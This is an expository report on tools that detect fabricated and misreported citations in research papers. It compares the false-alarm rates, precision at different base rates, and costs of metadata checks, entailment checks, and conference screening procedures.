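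Part of the explanation may be that the models did not search consistently. CiteAudit's developers examined several commercial models through their web interfaces and found that the models did not reliably search even when told to, and that the source of their evidence was often unclear. One run of a model could therefore rely on memory and another run of the same model on search results.

CiteAudit's system relies less on the model. A program runs a Google search and retrieves the pages, and Gemini 3 Flash compares them with the reference. If they don't match, the program searches Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records, and it flags the reference only if a second comparison also fails. The system therefore doesn't flag a real paper just because one record is missing, which probably helps to explain its low false-positive rate, though the developers tested it only on their own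 benchmark. The system also accepts a reference without any search if its embedding is similar enough to that of a reference it has already verified. This shortcut is risky because a reference with a slightly wrong title or a changed author might be similar enough to be accepted.

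## How often real references are flagged

Authors often cite a work in a form that differs from the publisher's record, for instance without its subtitle or some of its co-authors. A reader can still find the work, but a checker may flag the reference as nonexistent. Because fabricated references are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct flags.

### Altered real references

The full title of the "Programming Is Hard" paper has 111 characters, including the subtitle "Educational Opportunities and Challenges of AI Code Generation". The table shows how some ordinary changes affect its title similarity.

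| Change to the title | Edits | Similarity | Result at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long dash typed as a hyphen | 1 | 1 − 1/111 = 0.99 | Accepted |
| "And" replaced by "&" | 3 | 1 − 3/111 = 0.97 | Accepted |
| "AI" written out as "artificial intelligence" | 21 | 1 − 21/132 = 0.84 | Flagged |
| "Opportunities" and "challenges" swapped | 20 | 1 − 20/111 = 0.82 | Flagged |
| Subtitle left out | 64 | 1 − 64/111 = 0.42 | Flagged |

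Some checkers allow for such changes. bibtex-updater, from Kim and colleagues, sorts the words of both titles before comparing them, so swapping two words makes no difference. A subtitle rule would handle the last row. Translated and renamed titles are harder to match.

Author lists vary too. Denny and colleagues found that one paper credits the report *Computing Curricula 2020* to "CC Taskforce" while another names four people. They accepted both references, along with most others to such reports.

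A test could measure these false alarms by rewording and shortening real references as authors do, then counting how many each checker flags. No published test seems to measure this separately. The main benchmarks alter real references, but they label many of the altered versions false. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) labels a reference hallucinated if its title is paraphrased, if one co-author is missing or if the year is off by one. *CiteAudit* also treats paraphrased titles as fake. In one of its case studies, several existing tools accepted a reference to a real arXiv paper with a slightly wrong title, while its own system flagged the reference, which *CiteAudit* presents as the better result.

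Kim and colleagues included several kinds of altered real reference in HALLMARK. Someone who only wants to know whether a work exists would count flags on these references as false alarms. The table shows how many of each kind bibtex-updater flagged. For comparison, it flagged 5.1% of the entries labelled real.

| Change to a real reference | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Title changed by a word or two, a hyphen, a spelling or an abbreviation | 88.5% |
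| arXiv preprint cited as a conference paper | 67.7% |
| arXiv preprint with the wrong venue and year | 61.2% |
| Wrong conference | 44.7% |
| Middle authors missing, without "et al." | 21.9% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday variations. The first row combines harmless changes, such as a missing hyphen, with replaced words that a reader would want to know about, and the venue errors are also real mistakes. Still, a checker with a low false-positive rate on clean records can evidently flag most real works whose titles are slightly wrong.

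Li and colleagues come closest to directly testing how checkers handle harmless changes. Their 1,023 real references include 338 exact copies of the official record. In another 342, they abbreviated the venue, reduced authors' names to initials or changed the capitals in the title. In the other 343, they cut the author list to the first author and "et al." They gave each checker the references both as BibTeX entries and as a typeset PDF. Most checkers could also return "potential", meaning that a person should look at the reference, but Hallucinator and GPTZero could not. CiteTracer is Li and colleagues' own system.

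| Checker | BibTeX: called false | BibTeX: "potential" | PDF: called false | PDF: "potential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Hallucinator | 3.0% | – | 17.1% | – |
| CiteTracer | 3.3% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | – | – | 37.2% | – |

The results combine exact and altered references. Even if every false alarm in the BibTeX test fell on the 685 altered references, GPT-5.5 flagged at most 9% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 at most 3.5%. Routine abbreviations therefore seem to cause few false alarms when the fields are already separate. Hallucinator's false alarm rate was much higher on PDFs than on BibTeX. Its PDF result covers only 579 of the 1,015 real references in that test, presumably because it failed to extract the rest.

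False alarms were much more common when a real reference contained a detail that no index could confirm. Li and colleagues took 180 real references and added an invented volume, page range, publisher or location where the indexes listed none. GPT-5.5 called at least 154 of them hallucinated, although the title, authors, venue and year were still correct. It did better on 91 references that gave one author's name as a nickname, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", or in a different transliteration, and recognised 71 of them as name variants. CiteTracer labelled all 271 references in both groups "potential", as intended, but Li and colleagues designed it around the same categories.

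### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five research tools using three documents with 104 references in total. They checked each reference by hand and judged 71 correct and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Real references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
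| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 18 (55%) | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 29 (88%) | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 31 (94%) | 48% |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 32 (97%) | 47% |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 24 (73%) | 31% |

At these rates, a paper with 50 correct references would get about 14 false flags from HalluCiteChecker and 25 from RefChecker. About half of each tool's flags were right, except HalRef's, so the other four tools differ mainly in how often they flag references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. HalRef did no better than chance, since 32% of all references were problematic and 31% of its flags were right.

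The sample is too small for a firm ranking. The 95% interval for HalluCiteChecker's false-positive rate is about 19% to 40%, and the true uncertainty is larger because one document supplied 65 of the references and 26 of the 33 problems. Badalova and Mayr also counted mismatched venues, faulty DOIs and wrong publication status as problems, so the second column isn't a detection rate for fabricated references.

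Some of the tools were also designed for narrower tasks. HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, so it may flag real works from other fields. HalRef expects the two-column ACL layout or a ready-made BibTeX file. Badalova and Mayr gave each tool the input formats it supported, including BibTeX where possible. They list PDF extraction, BibTeX formatting and restricted database access among the practical difficulties.

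Hallucinator's results varied greatly between tests. It flagged 3% of the real references that Li and colleagues supplied as BibTeX, but 39% of those in Badalova and Mayr's test. Its detection rate was also much higher in the latter test, at 88% compared with 24%. Both rates may be higher because the tool flagged references more readily, possibly because Badalova and Mayr counted milder warnings as flags.

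### What flagged references turned out to be

Audits of published papers show which kinds of references cause false alarms, because people reviewed the flags. The table compares three of these audits. The column for Denny and colleagues covers the 828 author mismatches they coded by hand.

| What the flagged reference was | Xu and colleagues (2,530) | İlter (326) | Denny and colleagues (828) |
|---|---|---|---|
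| Fabricated or untraceable | 603 (24%) | 13 (4%) | about 17 (2%) |
| Real work with wrong details | 136 (5%) | 4 (1%) | about 230 (28%) |
| Real work, acceptably cited | 1,301 (51%) | 208 (64%) | 352 (43%) |
| Not a scholarly work | 490 (19%) | 79 (24%) | removed earlier |
| Damaged in extraction or in the database | removed earlier | 18 (6%) | 229 (28%) |
| Unresolved | 0 | 4 (1%) | 0 |

Xu and colleagues combine the first two rows and count 51.4% of the flagged references as valid, 19.4% as non-academic and 29.2% as invalid.

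The figure of 17 for Denny and colleagues is an inference. The 17 fabricated references they found with real titles probably came from the author check, and the other 13 from a group of 239 references whose titles had no match in Semantic Scholar. If so, only about 5% of those 239 references were fabricated.

The share of flagged references that are fabricated depends heavily on what triggers a flag. Xu and colleagues' checker flags a reference only after every search in its cascade has failed, so most references to real works are never flagged. İlter reviewed every reference that the first pass had classed as a partial match, not found, or pointing to a different work. Denny and colleagues looked at references whose titles matched but whose authors didn't, and references to real papers often omit authors.

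İlter's results also show the cost of reviewing fewer references:

| References sent to a person | Number | Fabricated | Precision | Share of the 13 fabrications found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: not found, or identifier leads to another work | 49 | 5 | 10% | 38% |
| Second pass: not found, or title matches but authors differ | 205 | 11 | 5% | 85% |
| All 326 references in the queue | 326 | 13 | 4% | 100% |

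The shortest list has the highest precision but misses most of the fabrications. The last row reaches 100% recall by definition, because İlter didn't search for fabrications among the 8,645 references that the program had verified.

### Precision when fabrications are rare

Kim and colleagues estimate precision for a conference where 2% of references are fabricated. At that base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro working from memory is the most precise of the independent checkers they tested. It detects 47.6% of false entries and wrongly flags 5.0% of real ones. The table applies these two percentages to 100,000 references at three base rates. The second base rate is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv preprints in 2025, as quoted by Badalova and Mayr, and the third is the share of references in conference papers that Xu and colleagues confirmed as invalid.

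| Base rate | Fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Real but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 952 | 4,900 | 16% |
| 0.39% | 390 | 186 | 4,981 | 3.6% |
| 0.034% | 34 | 16 | 4,998 | 0.3% |

Almost all the references are real in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, while the number of correct flags falls with the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer would look up about six flagged references for each fabrication found, and at 0.034%, about 310.

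The 2% figure has little support. Kim and colleagues call a range of 1% to 5% realistic for a conference, but they also say that published findings leave the rate quite uncertain and that it should be treated as an estimate. The incident studies they draw on count affected papers, and the share of papers with at least one fabrication is much higher than the share of references that are fabricated. For example, they cite GPTZero, which found 53 affected papers among the 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1%. GPTZero listed about 100 fabricated references. At about 50 references per paper, which Kim and colleagues assume elsewhere, that is 0.04% of references. GPTZero may have missed some, but it would have had to miss about 98% of them for the true rate to be 2%. Kim and colleagues also report that the rate they measured in real submissions was indistinguishable from zero. A base rate of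 2% may suit papers that already look suspicious, but it is probably far too high for a whole conference.

The precision formula can be rearranged to show how few false alarms a checker can afford. For at least half of its flags to be right,

f ≤ d × b ÷ (1 − b)

where f is the false-positive rate, d the detection rate and b the base rate. A checker that detects 90% of fabrications would need a false-positive rate of at most 1.8% at a base rate of 2%, 0.35% at 0.39%, and 0.03% at 0.034%. None of the checkers in HALLMARK's main results had a false-positive rate below 3.7%.

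At a given base rate, a checker's precision depends on the ratio of its detection rate to its false-positive rate, so a low false-positive rate isn't enough if the checker catches very little. HALLMARK's DOI-only checker has a slightly lower false-positive rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it detects so few false entries that its precision at a 2% base rate is only 9%. Because the ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, checkers rank in the same order by precision at every base rate, and Kim and colleagues can compare them without knowing how common fabrications are. Precision itself still falls sharply as fabrications become rarer. The cascade of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best ratio, would have a precision of about 35% at a base rate of 2% but only 0.9% at 0.034%.

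If a checker flags 5% of real references and its errors are independent, 92% of papers with 50 real references will get at least one false flag. Errors cluster in practice, so the true share would be lower, but a flag on its own would still be weak evidence that a paper cites a nonexistent work.

### Why benchmark and corpus rates differ

Xu and colleagues' checker seems to wrongly flag a far smaller share of references than any in HALLMARK. Of about 2.2 million references, it flagged 1,791 that turned out to be valid or non-academic, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. If bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 5.1% of the same references, it would produce about 112,000 false alarms. Xu and colleagues' reviewers, working at the same pace, would need almost four years to check them all.

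The two rates measure different things because Xu and colleagues' checker compares only titles, whereas bibtex-updater also compares the authors, venue and year. Each extra comparison can produce false alarms. Denny and colleagues' author check flagged 1,278 (3.2%) of the 39,620 references that their program had linked to an ACM record, and probably only about 17 of the flagged references were fabricated. The 3.2% rate is much closer to the benchmark rates, even though the references came from published papers.

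The 0.08% figure also excludes the extraction errors that Xu and colleagues removed before counting flags, so the checker's raw false-positive rate may have been several times higher.

The false-positive rate also depends on how a test scores undecided references. bibtex-updater could neither confirm nor refute 14% of HALLMARK's main entries. Kim and colleagues count these as accepted when they report the false-positive rate of 5.1%. Counting them as flagged would raise that rate to 14.0% and the detection rate from 82.0% to 98.7%. Xu and colleagues' checker has no undecided category. It keeps searching and flags whatever it still can't find.

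Some differences between benchmarks and ordinary papers make the benchmarks' false alarm rates too low. Kim and colleagues included a real reference in HALLMARK only if at least two databases contained its title and its authors and venue matched the record. This rule excludes theses, technical reports and other poorly indexed works, which cause many of the false alarms in audits. *CiteAudit* likewise counts a reference found in a manuscript as real only if all its main fields match the official record. It labels a real work cited with the wrong venue as fake, so flagging that reference counts as a correct detection.

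Even among references that pass this test, the risk of a false alarm depends on the source. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged some real references from manuscripts and other public sources, but none from bibliographic databases.

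## Checking whether a source supports the claim

A reference can have the right title, authors, journal and year, and so pass every check described so far, even when the source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. For example, in 1980 Porter and Jick published a short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter has more than 1,700 citations in Google Scholar and that many authors cite it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.

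An entailment check looks for this kind of error by comparing the citing sentence with the text of the source. The name comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Reviewers rarely make this comparison systematically. The 12 reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed gave it low priority and looked up only some of the citations. Fang and colleagues also read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six computing conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

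### How often authors misreport their sources

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have measured how often cited sources fail to support the claims attributed to them. They call any statement attributed to a source a "quotation", even if it isn't word for word. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major error. In one major error, a paper cited a source for the claim that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact memory span, but the source never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor one, a paper reported "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

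The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate showed no trend over that period, so the use of language models can't explain these figures. The rate varies widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) had put the total higher, at 25.4%, but authors have not become more careful since then. Some studies report only how many references they checked, and an author may quote the same reference several times, so dividing the errors by the number of references inflates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the rate for the 28 older studies fell to 17.0%.

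Misreported sources are therefore far more common than fabricated references, which make up well under 1% of all references in most audits. A tool that checks whether sources support claims has many more real errors to find, so false alarms reduce its precision less.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The check starts by isolating the claim that the citation is meant to support. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole manuscript. The system finds each sentence with a citation marker and uses a language model to decide which words belong to which marker. If a sentence cites one source for a method's accuracy and another for its speed, the system checks each claim against its own source.

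He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, go further and rewrite the claim. Suppose a paper contains the sentence: "Since addiction is rare in hospital patients (Porter and Jick, 1980), doctors should treat pain more readily." Their method would drop the recommendation, which is the citing author's own, and produce something like "The study found that addiction is rare in hospital patients." Starting with "The study" helps because models sometimes failed to recognise that an author-year phrase referred to the paper they were given. If a source is cited for several statements, the method joins them with "and" so that the model considers all of them.

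Next, the program needs the source's text. RefVerifier looks for a free copy in arXiv, the ACL Anthology and several open-access services, then compares the title on the first page with the reference to check that it has the right paper.

The program then looks for passages that bear on the claim. One approach splits the source into short passages, ranks them by shared words and by embeddings, and has a second model reorder the best ones. Another gives a language model the entire text. *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this and tells the model to copy the relevant passages word for word. A model may paraphrase anyway, so He and colleagues match each returned sentence to a sentence in the source and discard any that has no match.

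A classifier then compares the passages with the claim. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, save money by starting with a small inference model. For each window *w* of three consecutive sentences, the model estimates the probability that *w* entails the claim and the probability that *w* contradicts it. BibAgent takes the highest value of each:

E = max P(entails | w, claim)

C = max P(contradicts | w, claim)

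If E is above 0.9, BibAgent accepts the citation, and if C is above 0.9, it reports an error. If both scores are low or they conflict, it repeats the test with the neighbouring sentences of the citing paper added to the claim. A large reasoning model then judges the remaining cases several times, and BibAgent returns "undecidable" if fewer than 60% of the answers agree. Because a single window can decide the result in the first stage, BibAgent may accept an overstated claim when the cited paper reports a finding in one place and its limits several pages later.

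Finally, the program should show its evidence. RefVerifier displays the manuscript beside its verdicts and opens the cited paper at the relevant passage, so a reviewer can judge whether the passage supports the claim without having to search for it.

### Four claims about one letter

The table applies four common verdicts to constructed claims about the 1980 letter.

| Claim that cites the letter | Verdict |
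|---|---|
| Addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction | Supported |
| Addiction is rare among patients who take opioids | Partly supported: true of the patients in the letter, but the claim covers everyone |
| Patients who take opioids at home for years rarely become addicted | Not addressed |
| Addiction was common among hospital patients with no history of it | Contradicted |

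The first claim repeats the letter's finding with both of its limits. The second omits those limits, and the third applies the finding to people Porter and Jick did not study. All four sentences could cite the letter with the same error-free reference.

The middle verdicts are the hardest to separate. He and colleagues would probably class the second claim as a minor error and the third as a major one, while BibAgent has a single category, "scope extrapolation", that could cover both. The boundary is also unclear in three examples from *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025), where each source reports a weaker or more variable effect than the claim citing it. Haan labels the claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% lower risk of heart disease as partially supported, the claim that coffee cures cancer as unsupported, and the claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis as uncertain.

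### How well the systems do

The early benchmarks used abstracts. SciFact, which Wadden and colleagues released in 2020, pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with abstracts that support or refute them. RefVerifier placed the right evidence among its top three passages for 98% of a sample of SciFact claims, but on full biomedical papers it did so for 68% of 65 citations. An abstract contains only a few sentences to search, so high scores on SciFact don't carry over to whole papers.

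The table lists the main tests of complete systems that use full texts.

| System | Test set | Who set the correct verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefVerifier | 145 citations from eight manuscripts | Human annotation | 71% correct, four verdicts |
| He and colleagues' system | 144 citations in information science | Three experts | Macro F1 up to 0.69, three verdicts |
| SemanticCite | 112 citations from eight fields | GPT-4.1 | 66% correct, four verdicts |

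Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict with equal weight, so a program can't score well just by calling everything accurate. SemanticCite's 66% is the weakest evidence of the three, because it measures how often a small model agrees with a larger one. Haan acknowledges that the labels may carry GPT-4.1's biases.

RefVerifier's errors were mostly false alarms. Of the 118 claims the annotator labeled "supported", it labeled 25 "partially supported", so it wrongly downgraded at least 21% of the accurate citations. If 17% of citations were wrong, as in medicine, a checker with that false-positive rate would have a precision of at most 49%, even if it caught every error.

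Scores also depend on how partial support is counted. Mocan and colleagues ran their classifier on existing benchmarks that have only three verdicts, so they had to convert "partially supported" into one of them. On the full biomedical papers, accuracy was 72% when they counted it as "supported" and 32% when they counted it as "not enough information". On SciFact, accuracy was 91% and 65%, respectively.

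Finding the right passages matters more than how the claim is worded for the classifier. When Mocan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra the passages that human annotators had picked from the biomedical papers, its accuracy was 72% to 73%, compared with 59% to 64% when it used the top three passages from the retrieval stage. A more systematic study by He and colleagues tested 18 classifiers. A language model found 50% of the sentences that experts had marked as relevant when it searched with the original sentence, and 64% when it searched with the rewritten claim. For the nine classifiers trained on the task, the better evidence raised the average macro F1 from 0.44 to 0.55, the same as with evidence chosen by experts.

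There is less evidence for the other systems. After a demonstration of RefLens, 35 people rated it above 4 out of 5 for trust and usefulness, but Lee and colleagues left tests of its accuracy to future work. Samsonau (2026) reports 98.5% recall for *sciwrite-lint*, a checker that runs on the researcher's own computer, but the 68 errors in that test were citation commands and cross-references that pointed to nothing, which a program can find without reading any source. Samsonau also had Claude Sonnet review 379 of the tool's findings. It classified 60% as false alarms, but most of these came from database lookups, which Samsonau has since changed, so the 60% figure doesn't measure claim support either.

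Li and colleagues built a much larger benchmark to test BibAgent. They took one highly cited recent paper from each of 254 subject categories. A reasoning model wrote 25 false claims about each paper, and a second model and experts checked them. To prevent models from answering from memory, they used a paper only if a panel of models, given just its title, authors, venue and year, failed all ten questions about its contents. The 6,350 errors cover many fields, but a model wrote them to fit five categories, and authors' own mistakes may be less clear-cut.

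*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a similar test, SourceCheckup, which checked whether the sources that chatbots cited supported their medical statements. Some answers with working links were not fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

### Agreement between human judges

People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim, which limits how well any checker can score. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

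κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 0.73 across the seven studies that reported kappa. The three experts who labelled He and colleagues' citations reached 0.75.

Suppose two readers each judge 17 of 100 quotations wrong. They would agree on about 72 by chance, so a kappa of 0.73 means they agree on about 92. Both would reject about 13 quotations, and each would reject about four more that the other accepts. If we treat the first reader's verdicts as correct, the second reader's detection rate and precision would both be about 78%.

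Scored the same way as He and colleagues' classifiers, this second reader would have a macro F1 of about 0.87. The best classifier scored 0.69, which suggests that the classifiers are less reliable than a second expert, even though they had the harder task of distinguishing three verdicts. GPT-5-mini, one of the classifiers, scored 0.75 when given claims and evidence that people had prepared.

### Missing texts

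To check whether a source supports a claim, a program needs the source's text. Mocan and colleagues looked for the full text of 992 references from 23 papers and found it for 571, or 57.6%. The share was 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 missing texts, 231 had no free copy. Their program missed free copies of another 113, so a better search could raise the share found to about 69%. A journal or university could find more through its subscriptions.

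Many systems fall back on the abstract, but Haan notes that abstracts rarely include the conditions and limitations that determine whether a claim overstates the source. The full text doesn't help much if the program picks the wrong passages. Classifiers trained by He et al. scored an average of 0.44 with only the abstract, and three of the four methods of searching the full text did no better.

For paywalled sources, BibAgent instead collects open-access papers that cite the same source and judges the claim by a vote based on how those papers describe it. This could catch a description that no other paper shares. The method is least reliable when a misreading has spread. More than 80% of the citations to the 1980 letter left out the restriction to hospital patients, so a vote among the citing papers could easily confirm the error.

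### Shared and background citations

A sentence with several citations is difficult to check because each source may support only part of it. If one paper shows that exercise lowers blood pressure and another shows that it improves sleep, an author can correctly cite both for a sentence that makes both claims. SemanticCite checks each source separately, so it may label both citations partially supported. Haan excluded sentences with more than one citation from the data, so the 66% accuracy does not cover them.

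Other citations come with no specific claim for a program to check. If a list of papers follows "many researchers have studied opioid addiction", a program can check at most whether the papers are about opioid addiction. Samsonau sorts citations by purpose and gives a failed background citation one-fifth the weight of a failed citation offered as evidence. RefVerifier also labels background claims but still gives them a verdict.

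An entailment check can also approve a citation that an expert would reject. Authors often cite a review article for a result that comes from another paper. Many of the medical studies count this as an error, and Baethge and Jergas put its frequency at 5.3%. Because the review contains the claim, a program that reads only the review should find the claim supported.

### What the check adds for nonexistent references

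An entailment check can't confirm that a reference is fabricated, because a fabricated source has no text to check. If the program finds no source, it should record the claim as "not checked". BibAgent instead labels a reference a "ghost citation" if neither a DOI nor a repository search leads to a convincing match. That label is too strong, since audits have found that most references that fail such searches are real works.

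Judging a source by its title is also risky. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, instructs its judging model to count a source as supporting the claim if only the title is available and it looks relevant. Language models invent titles that fit the sentence, so a fabricated reference would often meet this standard.

The check is more useful when an earlier stage has linked a fabricated reference to a real paper, for instance because the reference carries the DOI of an unrelated article. An entailment check against that article would find nothing about the claim and return "not addressed", which should prompt a person to compare the reference with the article. Comparing the titles would reveal the mismatch sooner and with less computation, so the entailment check mainly catches mismatches missed by careless or overly lenient matching.

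Comparing a source's content with the claim it is cited for can also catch errors that no metadata check would find. Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, describes citing a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne when the right source was their 2007 paper. Both papers exist and the bibliographic details were accurate, so the mistake could be found only by checking the paper's content.

A "not addressed" verdict can also result from downloading the wrong paper. Mocan and colleagues audited their downloads and found that 7% of the files were not the cited work, despite the title check. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the program read the right paper before blaming the author.

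A "supported" verdict does not show that the reference is correct. The chimeric Self-Refine reference has invented authors, but its arXiv number leads to the real paper, which may well support the citing sentence. Entailment checks therefore can't replace comparing titles and authors. *CiteAudit* and similar benchmarks can't show how much entailment checks would add, because their labels cover only whether a work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly.

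### Cost

He and colleagues estimate that checking a citation with their system costs $0.011 to $0.012. About a cent of that pays for a model to read the full text of the source. Medical authors cite each reference about 1.6 times on average, so checking a paper with 50 references would cost roughly 90 cents if the full text of every source were available. At the same rate, checking Xu and colleagues' collection of 2.2 million references would cost about $40,000.

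Metadata checks cost almost nothing. According to Samsonau, OpenAlex accepts up to 200 DOIs in one free query, so a program can look up 10,000 DOIs with 50 queries. By comparison, checking 10,000 citations with the system from Samsonau and his colleagues would cost $110 to $122.

The difference in time is just as large. RefVerifier took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, most of it spent finding and downloading the sources, while HalluCiteChecker takes about seven seconds per paper to check whether the references exist. For a paper with 50 references, sciwrite-lint needs about 800 model calls and up to 30 minutes on its first run, though this includes checking the cited papers themselves.

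These figures don't include human review of the flags. A wrong "partially supported" verdict takes longer to dismiss than a wrong "not found", because the reviewer has to read and consider the passage. He and colleagues suggest that journals with many papers to check limit the entailment check to the citations that matter most, such as those behind a paper's main conclusions, figures or choice of method.

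## Screening submissions at a conference or journal

No checker is accurate enough to reject papers on its own, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a person still needs to review every flag. Screening therefore takes mostly human time, and at a conference most of that time comes from volunteers with a deadline a few weeks away.

### A screening procedure

The steps below combine recommendations from the audits with what ICLR (a machine learning conference) and ACL (a computational linguistics conference) did in 2026.

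| Step | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Author self-check | Authors run a checker on their own reference list and fix what it finds | Authors |
| Automatic screen | Software extracts every reference and looks it up | The venue, at a few cents per paper |
| Second database pass | Software searches other databases and the web for unmatched references | The venue |
| Human review | People search by hand for whatever is still missing | Area chairs and program chairs, or a journal's staff |
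| Author reply | Authors produce the source or explain the error | Authors, and whoever reads the replies |
| Decision | The venue clears the paper, asks for a correction or rejects it | Authors; also reviewers, if a late rejection wastes their work |

The venue should first publish its definition of a fabricated reference, because Kim and colleagues found that venues haven't agreed on one. It could follow the cautious approach of Denny and colleagues, who don't count a reference as hallucinated for leaving out authors or a publication venue if the remaining details are correct and identify a real work.

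Authors can check references more easily than anyone else. They have the BibTeX file, so nothing gets lost in extraction, and they should have the sources too. Sakai and colleagues suggest adding a reference checker to ACL pubcheck, a toolkit for ACL authors. Identifiers also help, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles ACL submissions, already asks for a DOI for every cited work where possible, or otherwise a link to the ACL Anthology (Reiter, 2026, *please follow the rules for arr acl papers*).

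Some tools also correct the errors they find. According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, RefChecker writes a corrected BibTeX entry for each error. This helps with a misspelt name, but an author who accepts a "correction" to a fabricated reference may end up citing a real paper they have never read.

Conferences that review papers anonymously have to be careful about sending submissions to an outside service. ACL ran its automated check only on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. A venue that wants to screen earlier can run an open-source checker on its own machines.

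Editors or program chairs should hear from the author about a suspect reference before deciding on the submission. An author who cites a thesis that exists only on paper can photograph the title page, while a reviewer might search for an hour and find nothing. References that the software recorded as "not checked" need another lookup before anyone asks the author about them.

### An example with 10,000 submissions

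Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions with 40 references each, and 0.1% of these 400,000 references are fabricated. This assumed rate is about three times the share that Xu and colleagues confirmed as invalid in published papers. Suppose also that the automatic screen flags 2% of all references, including 90% of the fabricated ones, and that the second pass then clears three-quarters of the flagged references, including 20 fabricated ones.

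| Stage | References left to check | Fabricated among them | Hours at 10 minutes each | Hours at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 400,000 | 400 | 66,667 | 400,000 |
| After the automatic screen | 8,000 | 360 | 1,333 | 8,000 |
| After the second pass | 2,000 | 340 | 333 | 2,000 |

The final flag rate of 0.5% is close to the 0.55% in Sakai and colleagues' audit. About 17% of the final flags are correct, which is between the 29% that Xu and colleagues confirmed and the 6% that Denny and colleagues did (30 of the 464 candidates they searched for by hand).

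The time estimates are less certain. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flags, which is about one hour per flag if everyone worked full time (160 hours each). They probably didn't all work full time, and independent reviewers double-checked each flag, so an hour is a high estimate for a single check. The ten-minute figure is an assumption for one person doing a quick search.

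The software costs much less than paying people to check its flags. Russinovich and colleagues report that running RefChecker on a whole venue cost about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, 10,000 submissions would cost $400. At the low estimate of ten minutes per flag, reviewers would need 333 hours, which would cost $10,000 at $30 an hour. If three people checked every flag, the total would be 1,000 hours.

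Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of the 1,660 real references in the final list to be nonexistent, the conference would make about 17 false accusations alongside up to 340 correct ones.

### Which papers to check first

Most papers with a flagged reference have only one, and it is usually a false alarm. Sakai and colleagues counted the flagged references in each paper from six computational-linguistics conferences, then checked them by hand until they had either confirmed a fabrication or cleared the paper.

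| Candidates in the paper | Papers | Papers with a fabrication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 85.7% |
| Total | 2,950 | 295 | 10.0% |

Sakai and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that parsing errors and failed matches rarely occur several times in a row, so several candidates in one paper are harder to dismiss as noise. They recommend a closer look at any paper with three or four candidates.

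However, a strict cutoff would miss most of the affected papers. Reviewing only papers with four or more candidates would have meant opening 77 papers and finding 59 of the 295 that contained a fabrication (20%). A cutoff of three would have meant opening 168 papers to find 96, and a cutoff of two would have meant opening 694 to find 172.

Counting papers also overstates the time saved, because papers with many candidates take longer to check. The 77 papers contain 523 candidates, so a reviewer checks about nine candidates for each affected paper found, compared with about 18 among papers with a single candidate. The reviewer therefore checks roughly half as many references per affected paper found, but only a fourteenth as many papers. The saving in references grows if the reviewer stops checking each paper at the first confirmed fabrication.

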